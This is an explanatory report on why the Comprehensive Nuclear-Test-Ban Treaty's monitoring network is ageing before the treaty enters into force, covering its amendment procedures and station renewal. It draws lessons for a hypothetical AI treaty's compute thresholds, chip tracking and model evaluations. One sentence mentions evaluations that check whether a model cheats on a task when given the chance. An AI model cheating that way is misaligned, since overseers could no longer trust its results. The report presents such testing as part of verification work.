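# Obsolescence of verification systems designed long before a treaty enters into force

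## Entry into force, preparatory commissions and the problem of delay

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. It opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996, and 71 states signed that day, but as of December 2026 it is still not in force. Most of the monitoring stations meant to detect violations have nonetheless been running for years, and technicians are already replacing parts of them. The CTBTO, the Vienna body that builds and runs the stations, has so far put off much of this work by extending the life of major equipment. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) concedes that running equipment past its useful life is not viable.

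Verification is how states check that others are keeping a treaty, through sensors, data exchanges and inspections. In this case, negotiators fixed the methods in 1996 and engineers spent the next decades building the network, but the treaty has still not entered into force. Methods designed this early can become outdated before the treaty binds anyone. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could face the same problem, because governments would probably want to see working verification methods before they accepted limits.

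### Signature, ratification and the 44 states

Negotiators first settle a treaty's text. A government that signs the treaty endorses the text and signals that it means to join, and is then expected under international law to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, often after a vote in parliament. The state completes it by depositing a document with an agreed custodian, here the UN Secretary-General. Entry into force is the date on which the treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have ratified it. The treaty lag is the time between the fixing of the text, by adoption or opening for signature, and entry into force.

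Article XIV of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* sets an unusually strict condition for entry into force. All 44 states listed in Annex 2 must ratify the treaty, which then enters into force 180 days after the last of them deposits its ratification. The 44 are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the text, that took part in its 1996 session and that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having nuclear power or research reactors. The agency's lists date from December 1995 and April 1996. Nobody has revised the annex since, and it still lists one state as Zaire, a name the country dropped in 1997.

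Any one of these states can therefore delay the treaty's entry into force for all the others. *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* (Giovannini, 2021) reviews several proposals for getting round the rule, including a declaration by the ratifying states that the treaty is in force without all 44. Russia and members of the Non-Aligned Movement rejected these proposals, arguing that a ban would no longer be comprehensive if it did not bind nuclear-armed states outside it. The ratifying states meet regularly to encourage the rest to ratify, and held their fourteenth such conference in September 2025.

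Just before that conference, the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) listed 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, including those of 35 of the 44 Annex 2 states. Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the totals to 188 and 179, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). Tonga is not in Annex 2, so the count that determines entry into force stayed at 35. The other nine Annex 2 states are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

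Russia is on that list because it revoked its 2000 ratification. President Putin signed the law revoking it on 2 November 2023, as Kuramitsu (2023) reported in *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and the withdrawal took effect the next day. The UN's notice of the withdrawal, *Russian Federation* (2023), reproduces a letter in which the foreign minister confirms that Russia remains a signatory and will continue to take part in the preparatory work. The total number of ratifications does not show the loss, because Papua New Guinea later ratified and brought it back to 178, the figure the head of the CTBTO had given two weeks before the revocation in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2023). The number of Annex 2 ratifications fell from 36 to 35 and has not recovered. Daryl Kimball, who directs an American group that campaigns for the treaty, said in September 2026 that progress towards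 the nine missing Annex 2 ratifications had ground to a halt, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

### How long treaties wait

The test ban is an extreme case of something fairly common in arms control.

| Treaty | Opened for signature or signed | Entry into force | Treaty lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 1 year 8 months |
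| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Treaty on Open Skies (unarmed observation flights) | 24 March 1992 | 1 January 2002 | 9 years 9 months |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (size of US and Soviet underground tests) | 3 July 1974 | 11 December 1990 | 16 years 5 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Not in force in December 2026 | Over 30 years |

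The number of ratifications a treaty needs explains little of the delay before it enters into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years, though it needed 65 ratifications, which could come from any states, while the Threshold Test Ban Treaty needed only two and took sixteen years. Delay comes mostly from hesitation by states whose participation is essential.

Canada ratified the Treaty on Open Skies four months after signing it, as the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992* records, and then waited more than nine years for it to enter into force. The treaty required twenty ratifications, and NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* explains that these had to include every state obliged to accept eight or more observation flights, including Russia. The twentieth ratification arrived on 2 November 2001, and the treaty entered into force 60 days later. The Non-Proliferation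 Treaty also required ratification by particular states, but those states were its sponsors and wanted it to enter into force.

### Why a preparatory commission builds early

*The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (Bauer and O'Reilly, 2016) reports that in 1996 states thought entry into force was only a few years off, and quotes a participant in the Geneva talks who had assumed that all the nuclear weapon states would ratify. So the signatories created a preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. The founding document, *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), gives its aim as the "rapid and effective establishment" of the permanent organization.

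A preparatory commission is a temporary body of signatory states that sets up a treaty's organization and verification before entry into force. The body commonly called the CTBTO is legally the preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which does not yet exist. All signatories belong to the commission, and a Provisional Technical Secretariat, which opened in March 1997 and had 340 staff in July 2025, does the daily work. Besides preparing verification, the commission campaigns for the ratifications needed to bring the treaty into force, at which point the permanent organization would replace it.

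The commission has to build early because Article IV of the treaty requires that at entry into force the verification system "shall be capable of meeting the verification requirements". The treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of the 44 states ratifies, and six months is too short to build more than 300 stations in 89 countries, many of them at remote sites. The commission therefore has to build the system without knowing when the treaty will enter into force. Equipment begins to age as soon as it is installed, but the treaty's procedures for changing technical details become available only after entry into force.

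The treaty provides for a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories, called the International Monitoring System (IMS). Of the stations, 170 are seismic (50 primary and 120 auxiliary) and record ground shaking from underground explosions. Eleven hydroacoustic stations detect sound waves in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere. The other 80 are radionuclide stations, which test the air for radioactive particles. The plan also equips 40 of these to detect radioactive noble gases, which can seep out of an underground test. Data from the first three types of station are used to locate an explosion, and radionuclide readings can show that it was nuclear. A centre in Vienna analyses the data from all the stations and sends the results to the signatories. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories as meeting its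 specifications.

The early optimism faded as India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and the US Senate voted down ratification in 1999. Giovannini writes that construction of the network slowed but never stopped, partly because governments came to value data that their own intelligence systems could not match, and partly because supporters hoped a working network would win over the holdouts. That hope has not come true, but the data is still valued. The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026) calls the network's information on North Korea's tests indispensable.

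Signatories disagree about whether to fully maintain the provisional network. Mayhew and Höfter report in *Navigating the CTBTO* that some regard the IMS as deployed only for qualification purposes until entry into force, and would not fully maintain it now. Others answer that neglect would make the eventual bill much larger, and that the data are already useful. The wording of Article IV supports the first group, since it sets a standard only for the day of entry into force. But to save money this way and still meet that standard, the commission would need to know roughly when the treaty will enter into force, and it would need more than 180 days' warning.

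Sensors can run provisionally before a treaty enters into force, but even with full funding, on-site inspections cannot take place, because states have no right to demand them until then. Kimball gave an example in a second talk, *The CTBT at 30: Reinforcing the Norm Against Testing* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the United States alleged that China had set off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Data from the IMS and civilian seismic networks proved inconclusive. An inspection team might have helped to settle the question, but the commission has no power to send one, although it has been training people for such inspections for years.

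### Wear, supersession and loss of target

"Obsolete" covers several different troubles, and they call for different remedies.

Wear is obsolescence in which equipment fails or its spare parts are no longer made. It affected parts of the IMS early because the commission took over some existing national stations, and Mayhew and Höfter trace the obsolescence of some older sites to this. A competent engineer with enough funding can usually fix it.

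In supersession, the design still works but a better method exists. Giovannini cites satellites as an example from the test ban. Negotiators left them out of the IMS because they considered them too expensive, but commercial satellite images have since become cheap and plentiful. Engineers alone cannot decide whether such an improvement justifies changing an agreed design.

The third kind, loss of target, is harder to notice. A measure still gives readings, but they no longer track what the treaty is meant to limit. Suppose a parent uses the landline bill to judge how much a teenager talks to friends. Once the teenager gets a mobile phone, the bill is still accurate but no longer shows how much they talk. A newer landline would not help, so the parent has to measure something else.

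Fortunately for the test ban, delay has not made seismic monitoring obsolete. Underground nuclear explosions shake the ground in 2026 just as they did in 1996, so a working seismic station can still detect them. The Arms Control Association acknowledges that very small explosions may escape the network, but this reflects the network's limited sensitivity, not a change in the signal that explosions produce.

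### Where international commitments on AI stand

No AI treaty with verification exists. Governments and companies have so far produced only voluntary measures and proposals. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to work out a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

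Two weeks before that, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

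The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments within the United States ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Under it, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors hired by the companies would give a foreign government much less assurance than a treaty's inspectors could.

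Guterres's year would cover the framework at most. If the framework produced a treaty, the treaty lag would begin only then, and even the quickest treaty in the table took twenty months. Like the slow treaties, an AI treaty would probably also depend on particular states, since a limit that left out the United States or China would have little effect.

Suppose that signatories again set up a preparatory commission to work until the treaty enters into force, this time for AI. Such a body is hypothetical, but one can guess at much of its work. It might set compute thresholds. Training compute is the total number of calculations that developers run over data to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication), and a compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies to the model. The body might also devise ways to track AI chips,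 the specialized processors on which developers train and run large models, so that states could check who holds them and where. And it might prepare evaluations, which test what a model can or will do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it cheats on a task when it has the chance. An evaluation protocol is a fixed set of such tests with rules for running them.

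## Which parts of a verification design can be changed before entry into force

Where negotiators put each detail in the agreement would determine how much of its own work a preparatory body could later revise. The CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), an edition of the test-ban treaty with its attachments, runs to more than 130 pages, and almost nothing in them can change before entry into force. But the preparatory commission can rewrite the accompanying manuals and equipment specifications whenever its members agree.

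The treaty has 17 articles and a Protocol in three parts. Part I covers the IMS and the data centre in Vienna, Part II covers on-site inspections, and Part III covers measures to stop states mistaking chemical explosions, such as mining blasts, for nuclear ones. Annex 1 to the Protocol lists every station. Annex 2 lists the signal features that analysts may use to screen out earthquakes and other events that are clearly not nuclear tests. The articles, Protocol and annexes all have the force of treaty law, but negotiators made some of them much easier to change than others.

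| Part of the design | Examples of what it fixes | How it can change after entry into force | What is possible before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles; Protocol Part II | The ban itself; the maximum size of an inspection area | Amendment conference, then national ratifications | Nothing, short of a separate agreement |
| Protocol Parts I and III; Annexes 1 and 2 | Station sites; event-screening parameters | Simplified change procedure, without ratifications | The commission fills in blanks and collects corrections |
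| Operational manuals | Data formats; station requirements | Approval by the Executive Council | The commission writes and revises drafts |
| Equipment specifications | Required performance of instruments | As part of the manuals | The commission sets and revises them |

### Amending the articles and the inspection rules

Only a state party, meaning a state bound by the treaty, may propose an amendment. The Director-General, who will head the permanent organization's secretariat, circulates the proposal. If a majority of the parties support further consideration within 30 days, the Director-General calls an amendment conference, which can meet no sooner than 60 days after the proposal was circulated. To adopt the amendment, a majority of all parties, not just of those attending, must vote for it, and none may vote against it. The amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained,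 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

As the US government noted in its article-by-article analysis of the treaty (posted online by the Federation of American Scientists), each party can veto an amendment in two ways. It can vote no, or it can vote yes and then fail to ratify. A parliament can therefore block an amendment that its own government supported. In return, all parties are always bound by the same rules, whereas under many treaties an amendment binds only some members.

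The treaty would be hard to amend once in force. If the nine missing Annex 2 states ratified tomorrow and nobody else did, it would have 188 parties. An amendment would then need at least 95 yes votes and 95 national ratifications, and any one of the 188 parties could block it.

Part II of the Protocol is subject to this procedure too, although much of it looks like technical detail. It limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and, except during drilling, an inspection team to 40 people on the inspected state's territory. Even if better survey equipment let a team cover twice the area in the same time, raising the area limit would take a full amendment. Negotiators presumably wanted it that way, because these figures determine how far foreign inspectors can go inside a country.

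### The simplified change procedure

Article VII offers a simplified procedure for changing technical provisions in most of the rest of the Protocol without a formal amendment or new ratifications.

1. A state party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who promptly passes it to all parties and to the Executive Council, a body of 51 parties that the others elect.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates its consequences for the treaty.
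3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Executive Council checks that the change really is administrative or technical, and recommends for or against it.
4. The parties have 90 days from receiving the recommendation to object. If the Council favoured the change and nobody objects, the change is approved.
5. The change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties of the approval, unless the Council recommends or the parties decide on another period.

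The Director-General's 60-day period and the Council's 90-day period start at about the same time, so an unopposed change would take up to six months to approve and about a year to become binding. Changes to stations can take effect sooner because, under Article IV, the Council must as a rule recommend that they do so as soon as the Director-General announces their approval.

If a state objects, the matter goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year. The Conference first seeks consensus. If that fails, it waits 24 hours and then decides by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. It also decides whether the change counts as technical. A single state can therefore delay a change but cannot veto it, and may be bound by a change it opposed.

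The station changes that qualify under Article IV include changes to the number of stations using an existing technology and to a station's location, name and type, provided that the states directly affected agree. Annex 2 is more flexible because it introduces each list of features that analysts can use, such as an event's depth and the ratio between two kinds of seismic wave, with "inter alia". Analysts can therefore probably add a new feature without formally changing the annex.

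### Manuals and specifications

Operational manuals are not part of the treaty. After entry into force, the secretariat can change them with the approval of the Executive Council. On a matter of substance, approval requires 34 of the Council's 51 votes. The other parties only have to be notified.

Much of the design is in these manuals. The Protocol sets each seismic station's location and whether it belongs to the primary or the auxiliary network, then refers to the manual for its technical and operational requirements. The same goes for infrasound, hydroacoustic and radionuclide stations. The data centre has its own manual, with screening criteria that the centre is expected to develop progressively under the Protocol.

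Until the treaty enters into force, the preparatory commission sets the equipment specifications and can change them freely. A station officially joins the network once it meets all of the commission's technical specifications and sends reliable data, according to the CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*. But the commission's founding text places these specifications in the draft manuals, which the Executive Council will control once the treaty is in force.

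### Why the procedures are out of reach

Article VII applies "at any time after the entry into force" of the treaty, so for thirty years nobody has been able to use its quick procedure for small corrections. Until entry into force, there are no parties to propose a change or object to it, no Director-General to evaluate it and no Executive Council to make a recommendation. The Conference will first meet within 30 days of entry into force. *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008) notes that it will then have to approve the manuals and elect the first Council.

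According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, states cannot amend a treaty under its own provisions before it enters into force. They can instead negotiate a separate agreement, as they did in 1994 to change part of the 1982 law of the sea convention. Signatories of the test ban treaty could try the same, but the new agreement would also need their consent. Few states would risk this just to correct a list of coordinates, because it would give those now holding up the treaty another chance to bargain over terms.

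The commission can act before the test ban enters into force because its powers come from a separate treaty. Anthony Aust, a former British Foreign Office lawyer, explains in a CTBTO newsletter (2004) that a preparatory commission usually has no legal status and so cannot make treaties. The test ban's signatories created this one by a short treaty, unusually named "Text", and agreed that it would enter into force on adoption, without ratification. The commission could then sign binding agreements with the states hosting stations, covering construction, upgrades and maintenance. By April 2004 it had agreements or interim exchanges of letters for 322 of the 337 stations and laboratories.

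Signatories belong to the commission whether or not they have ratified, so China and the United States help decide what goes into the manuals for a treaty that does not yet bind them. The commission should decide by consensus, but if consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting can decide matters of substance. In principle, it can therefore settle an equipment specification over the objections of several governments.

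The commission has less freedom to change the station tables. Under its founding text, which the CTBTO prints after the treaty, it is to recommend to the first Conference any changes that experience suggests. The title of the United Nations' *Consideration of refinements to station coordinates and names/codes of some IMS facilities* (1998) indicates that the commission was discussing errors and adjustments in the tables by June 1998. More corrections followed in papers such as the United Nations' *Refinements to IMS station coordinates and codes* (2000), which went to the commission's committee on verification. Engineers can use these corrections, but the treaty's own tables remain as they were in 1996.

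The first Conference may not be able to adopt all the pending changes immediately. The treaty lets it approve documents that the commission has prepared, but Article IV requires changes to the station tables to go through the simplified change procedure, which needs a functioning Executive Council. On a strict reading, the permanent organization would spend its first months with tables that everyone knew were wrong.

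The commission can decide details that the treaty left open. Before the treaty opened for signature, India asked for its stations to be removed, and the negotiators replaced the entries with "to be determined". According to *Annex 1 to the Protocol*, the US government's analysis of the station tables, signatories agreed in November 1996 to let the commission choose the sites without the procedure in Article VII. They did the same for the exact positions of two stations in Niger and Saudi Arabia. Before entry into force, it was therefore easier to settle a detail the treaty left open than to correct a poor choice already written into it.

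### The noble gas compromise

In one case, negotiators deliberately left a technical choice partly open. Only 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations must be able to detect noble gases when the treaty enters into force. The commission recommends which 40, and the first Conference approves the list. At its first regular annual session, the Conference must decide on a plan to extend noble gas monitoring to the whole network.

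By 30 June 2025 the commission had installed 32 of the 40 systems and certified 26 (CTBTO, 2025). The Protocol requires a station to detect "relevant noble gases" and leaves the choice of equipment to the manual, so engineers can install newer and more sensitive systems without changing the Protocol. In this respect the wording has aged better than the plan for the other 40 stations, which depends on a Conference that has never met. Negotiators who expected entry into force within a few years had little reason to worry about such a delay.

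### Three changes, from easy to nearly impossible

A station's digitizer can be replaced without amending the treaty, because neither the treaty nor its annexes specify one. The digitizer converts the continuous electrical signal from a sensor into numbers that a computer can store and send. Digitizers wear out and manufacturers stop making them, and *Latest major upgrades at the IMS seismic stations* (Bazarragchaa and Bianchi, 2025) reports ageing and obsolescence in both seismic networks. The commission can approve a new model under its own specifications, agree on the work with the host state and check that the station still meets the requirements. It then has to train people to use the new model. The CTBTO's *Technical Training for IMS Infrasound Station Operators with Nanometrics Centaur Equipment* describes a planned course for a single commercial model, including how to keep track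 of its settings.

A slightly bigger upgrade at the same site could require a change to the treaty. Annex 1 gives the type of each seismic station, for instance whether it has one set of instruments or an array of them spread over several kilometres. Replacing a single set with an array would probably improve detection, but the station's type is one of the details that parties can change only through the simplified procedure.

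A station's location can be changed before entry into force. The treaty places infrasound station IS54 at Siple Station in Antarctica, but the CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station* reports that the United States has installed it at Palmer Station, about 1,400 kilometres away. Its position has been under discussion since at least 2000, when the United Nations published *Refinements to IMS station coordinates for stations IS4 and IS54*.

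If the treaty were in force, the United States could propose the new site, the Council could recommend it, and if nobody objected, the change could take effect within about six months. For now, the commission can build and run the station at Palmer, but the table still lists Siple. The mismatch matters little while the data are provisional. After entry into force, a state that disliked a reading from IS54 could complain that the station is not at the location listed in the treaty. The complaint would be weak because the parties could outvote it, but it would be better to avoid such disputes in the verification system's first year.

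Negotiators left satellite monitoring out of the IMS because of its cost, but they expected the question to return. Under Article IV(11), each party undertakes to help examine additional technologies, such as satellites and the detection of electromagnetic pulses. Parties could write some of the resulting measures into the manuals, but Article IV(23) requires a full amendment to add a monitoring technology to the IMS or remove one. Adding satellites would therefore face the highest barrier even after entry into force, though it would probably improve verification more than any number of new digitizers.

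There are only partial ways around this. A government may use its own satellite images to support a request for an on-site inspection. It may also offer the data centre extra data from a national station outside the IMS, at its own expense, but the station must meet the requirements in the manual for one of the existing networks, which a satellite could hardly do. Both routes favour states with good equipment of their own. The IMS was supposed to give every party the same evidence, but a country without satellites would have to trust another country's images.

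### Where an AI treaty might put its numbers

Suppose an AI agreement copied this structure, and an interim AI body, its hypothetical preparatory commission, did the technical work during the treaty lag. The agreement's negotiators would have to decide where in the structure to put a compute threshold, a definition of the chips to track and a suite of tests for models.

A FLOP threshold written into a treaty article would be fixed until entry into force and very hard to change afterwards. Putting it in an annex with a simplified change procedure would make it easier to change only after entry into force. Only a threshold set in a manual, or one that the treaty expressly left for the interim body to determine, could be updated before then.

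Governments may well refuse to leave a compute threshold outside the treaty's articles, where it would be easier to change. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would bring new developers under the rules, whereas moving an infrasound station does not change what the test ban prohibits. A parliament that had ratified the first number could fairly object that it had never approved the second, and calling the change "technical" would not answer that objection. Governments will therefore be under pressure to write the number into the articles because it matters, even though that is the worst place for a number that is likely to need revision.

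Negotiators would have more flexibility with chips. If an annex listed products by name, much as the test ban's tables list stations, the first new product after signature would make the list incomplete. Negotiators could instead describe in the annex what a covered chip can do and leave the list of models to a manual. The description could still go out of date, though probably more slowly than the list.

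A test suite fits most easily in a manual, like the test ban's screening criteria. The articles could require, much as the noble gas rule does, that working tests for certain dangers exist at entry into force, and let the interim body choose the tests. The score at which a model fails is harder to delegate. If a company may not release a model that fails, governments will want a say in that score for the same reason they will want one in the FLOP number.

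## The ageing of the test-ban monitoring stations and the cost of renewing them

In 2025 the CTBTO was still building some monitoring stations while renewing others. It certified IS16, a Chinese infrasound station that the treaty had listed 29 years earlier, and worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at facilities already in service.

### From installation to revalidation

Building a station begins with a site survey. According to the CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), the signatories' technical committee planned 55 surveys for that year and wanted to buy and install equipment for 18 seismic stations and one hydroacoustic station. The CTBTO counts a station as installed once its equipment is in place and testing can start. Certification comes later, and at the end of 2025 eight installed stations still lacked it.

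Sustainment is all the work that keeps a monitoring station performing to specification, from repairs to upgrades. Local operators run the stations, mostly under contract to the commission, and the secretariat in Vienna helps with problems they cannot fix. In 2025 the secretariat gave technical support to more than 130 stations, remotely or on site.

When repairs are no longer enough, a station needs recapitalization, which is the replacement or large-scale renovation of the station or its components at the end of their service life or once they are functionally obsolete. The scale varies widely. Bazarragchaa and Bianchi describe the relocation of an entire station in Russia and work on a 20-element Spanish seismic array that needed new equipment and a new power supply. After a change that significantly affects a station's performance, the secretariat reviews its certification, a step called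 revalidation, and the station then returns to normal operation.

The parts of a monitoring station age at different speeds. Computers may need replacing several times in 20 years, while other components last longer than planned. A station certified in 2003 might have a sensor from 2003, a digitizer from 2015 and a computer from last year.

The treaty makes host states responsible for operating and maintaining the 120 auxiliary seismic stations at their own expense. The commission pays only for authenticating the data and sending them to Vienna. Wealthy hosts often run their station as part of a larger national network with its own maintenance programme. Developing countries without such a network struggle to maintain theirs, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been paying to help them. Two Indonesian stations and one in Kazakhstan resumed operations in 2025.

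### The condition of the network in 2025

In a conference talk, *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment*, CTBTO officials Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025) classified 51% of the stations as in operation and maintenance, 36% as at the recapitalization stage, 9% as in major improvement and 4% as in installation and certification. With about 300 stations installed, 36% is a little over a hundred. A station at the recapitalization stage has equipment due for replacement, though it may still be working well.

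*Collaborating with Station Operators for Developing the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*, by Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco, describes a survey of station operators with similar findings. Most systems had been running for more than 16 years, and most stations had been revalidated at most once. About 60% of stations might need infrastructure work, mainly on the power system or equipment housing. Operators named the environment as their main risk and expected trouble within six years, above all from flooding and temperature swings. Some also reported theft.

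In *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*, Pérez Campos (2025) calls revalidation a proxy for recapitalization. Her chart shows that 60 of 273 certified stations had been revalidated since 2000. By that measure, almost four in five had never had a major renewal.

The network still works. In 2024 the infrasound stations delivered 97.5% of the data expected of them and the primary seismic stations 87.8%, according to the CTBTO. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in October 2026 that the system is more effective than the treaty's negotiators envisaged. The G-77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, noted at a meeting in Vienna that in the first half of 2026 availability fell somewhat for infrasound and radionuclide particle stations and rose for the auxiliary seismic, hydroacoustic and noble gas systems. These figures show no general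 decline so far, so the case for spending more rests on a forecast by the organization that would receive the money.

The forecast is reasonable because old equipment can keep producing good data until shortly before it fails, so availability figures would give late warning. The age of the equipment and the stock of spare parts are better guides, and both support the forecast.

### Estimating how long equipment will last

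To plan ahead, the secretariat needed an expected lifespan for each part of a station. According to Perez Campos and Grobbelaar, the estimates drew on manufacturers' expected lifetimes for some products, the secretariat's records of failures from 20 years of running the network, and operators' experience. The team also considered whether technicians could repair a part, whether its maker was likely to discontinue it, and when maintenance would cost more than replacement. It then used average costs to spread the network's needs over the 20 years from 2026.

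Lifespan is only one factor in deciding which station to upgrade first. In *Modelling IMS seismic and infrasound networks sustainment needs*, Doury, Ketata and Kramer explain how the secretariat ranks seismic and infrasound stations. It divides each station into subsystems and scores each subsystem on the probability and impact of a failure. For an infrasound sensor, the probability score is based on its age as a percentage of its expected lifetime. The impact score depends on whether the maker still produces or supports the model and on how many sensor sites the station has. The secretariat then combines the scores into one for the whole station, takes account of the station's data record, and assigns the upgrade to a two-year budget period.

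Two hypothetical stations have sensors that are 15 years old and should last 20. All the sensors have used 75% of their expected life, so they get the same probability score. But the first station has eight sites and uses a sensor model that is still sold, while the second has four sites and uses a discontinued model. The second station ranks higher on the list because one failure would take out a quarter of its sites and a replacement might not be available.

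Doury and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet cover all subsystems and leaves out how remote a station is and how hard it is to supply. The last two omissions matter because the network has stations in Antarctica and on small Pacific islands. The scores are recommendations, and staff still make the decisions.

### Why the secretariat does not wait for failure

Perez Campos and Grobbelaar reject running every instrument until it breaks, a policy that might seem cheapest, because a station could then send no data for a long time. To replace a broken digitizer at a remote station, someone has to order the part, ship it, get it through customs and travel to install it. The secretariat sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025. Agreements that ease customs clearance and exempt equipment from tax were in force with only 42 of the 89 host states.

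The secretariat gives priority to replacing components that fail often or would put a station out of action for a long time, and keeps reliable ones running past their planned lives. This is sensible, but it requires good records and a supply of spares. In 2025 the secretariat still had to make 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped meeting their mission requirements or were about to.

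Spare parts are getting scarce, and Perez Campos and Grobbelaar fear that specialized suppliers may disappear. The market for some of this equipment is small, and a manufacturer that sells a few dozen units to a treaty body and then waits 20 years for the next order has little reason to keep a production line open. The engineers who understood the original equipment also retire.

Another listed risk is that many stations could fail at around the same time because they are similar in age. The budget could cover repairs for a few failures a year, but perhaps not 30, and the secretariat would have too few technicians to send to that many stations.

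Ageing could also undermine trust in the data that stations still send. Each station has to authenticate its data so that recipients can check that nobody has altered them. This is essential because the host country usually operates the station and may one day come under suspicion itself. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar warn that delaying renewal may compromise authentication, and that quantum computing could defeat present protections. Readings from a working seismometer would then be of little use in a dispute.

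With fewer working stations, analysts would also locate events less precisely. One of the listed risks is that they could place a smaller share of events within an area of 1,000 square kilometres. The treaty limits inspection areas to that size, so inspectors sent to a less well-located event might search the wrong place. According to Pérez Campos, 22 stations detected North Korea's first test in 2006, and analysts placed it within 880 square kilometres. In 2017, 134 stations detected the sixth test, and the area shrank to 109 square kilometres. Much of the improvement came from the far larger explosion. The 2006 test is the more useful warning, because the area for a small explosion was fairly close to the limit even with 180 facilities in place.

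If the money does not come, the two officials suggest relying more on voluntary help and countries' own monitoring systems. That would keep some data flowing but make other signatories more dependent on the few states with good national networks.

### Repairs under the sea

A single failure matters most in the hydroacoustic network, which has only 11 stations. Some of them use hydrophones (underwater microphones) far offshore, connected to land by a cable. The tsunami after Chile's February 2010 earthquake wrecked the station at the Juan Fernández Islands in the Pacific, which did not return to service until 2014.

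The repair of one cable at Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean, shows how much preparation such work can require. The trunk cable that carries data ashore from the northern part of station HA8 needs repair. In 2025 a team travelled to the island to test the cable from the shore end and check the recording equipment. The secretariat ordered a new section of cable, inspected a candidate ship and formally requested delivery of the repair mission, which is scheduled for 2026. Staff also attended submarine cable conferences to learn about ships and cable supply, because a treaty body seldom buys either.

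The CTBTO includes the repair in its $96 million of procurement commitments for 2025 but doesn't list its price separately. It is also developing modular underwater systems. Engineers have successfully tested a prototype latch that lets a ship disconnect one unit without disturbing the others, but the modular system needs more testing before it can enter service. Until then, a fault in one part can require a major operation at sea.

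### How many renewals a year?

If the network had 300 stations that each lasted 20 years, and their ages were evenly spread, 15 would need renewal every year. In 2025 the secretariat revalidated ten stations, plus one noble gas system, so it would seem to be renewing stations at two-thirds of the necessary rate.

The two numbers measure different things. The fifteen are complete renewals, whereas a revalidation may follow the replacement of one important subsystem. The timing differs as well. The secretariat completed 13 recapitalization projects in 2025, but only ten of those facilities appear on its list of revalidations for the year. The list also includes a station in Norway that is not among the recapitalization projects. Another 49 projects were in progress, so the totals may be much higher in future years. A 20-element array and a station with a single set of instruments would each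 count as one, though the array takes far more work.

It is also unrealistic to assume that the facilities' ages are evenly spread. Pérez Campos gives the number of facilities installed by the time of each North Korean test. Adding 20 years to each test date shows how many would be due for renewal by then.

| Date | Facilities installed (stations and laboratories) | Added since previous date | When the added facilities turn 20 |
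|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 180 | 180 | By October 2026 |
| May 2009 | 252 | 72 | October 2026 to May 2029 |
| February 2013 | 286 | 34 | May 2029 to February 2033 |
| January 2016 | 301 | 15 | February 2033 to January 2036 |

By this rough estimate, 180 facilities should already have been renewed once. Even if all ten stations revalidated in 2025 are additional to the 60 in Pérez Campos's chart, about 110 facilities still need renewal, close to the number her 36% implies. The match is partly luck, because the table includes some laboratories and few parts last exactly 20 years, but it makes the official diagnosis more credible. The next 72 facilities will come due at about 27 a year, so the backlog would grow until 2029 if only 15 were renewed each year.

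Pérez Campos calls this backlog technical debt, a software engineering term for postponed work that must still be done. Extending the life of equipment saved money at the time, but it also moved the replacement of the early stations closer in time to that of the later ones.

### What the network has cost

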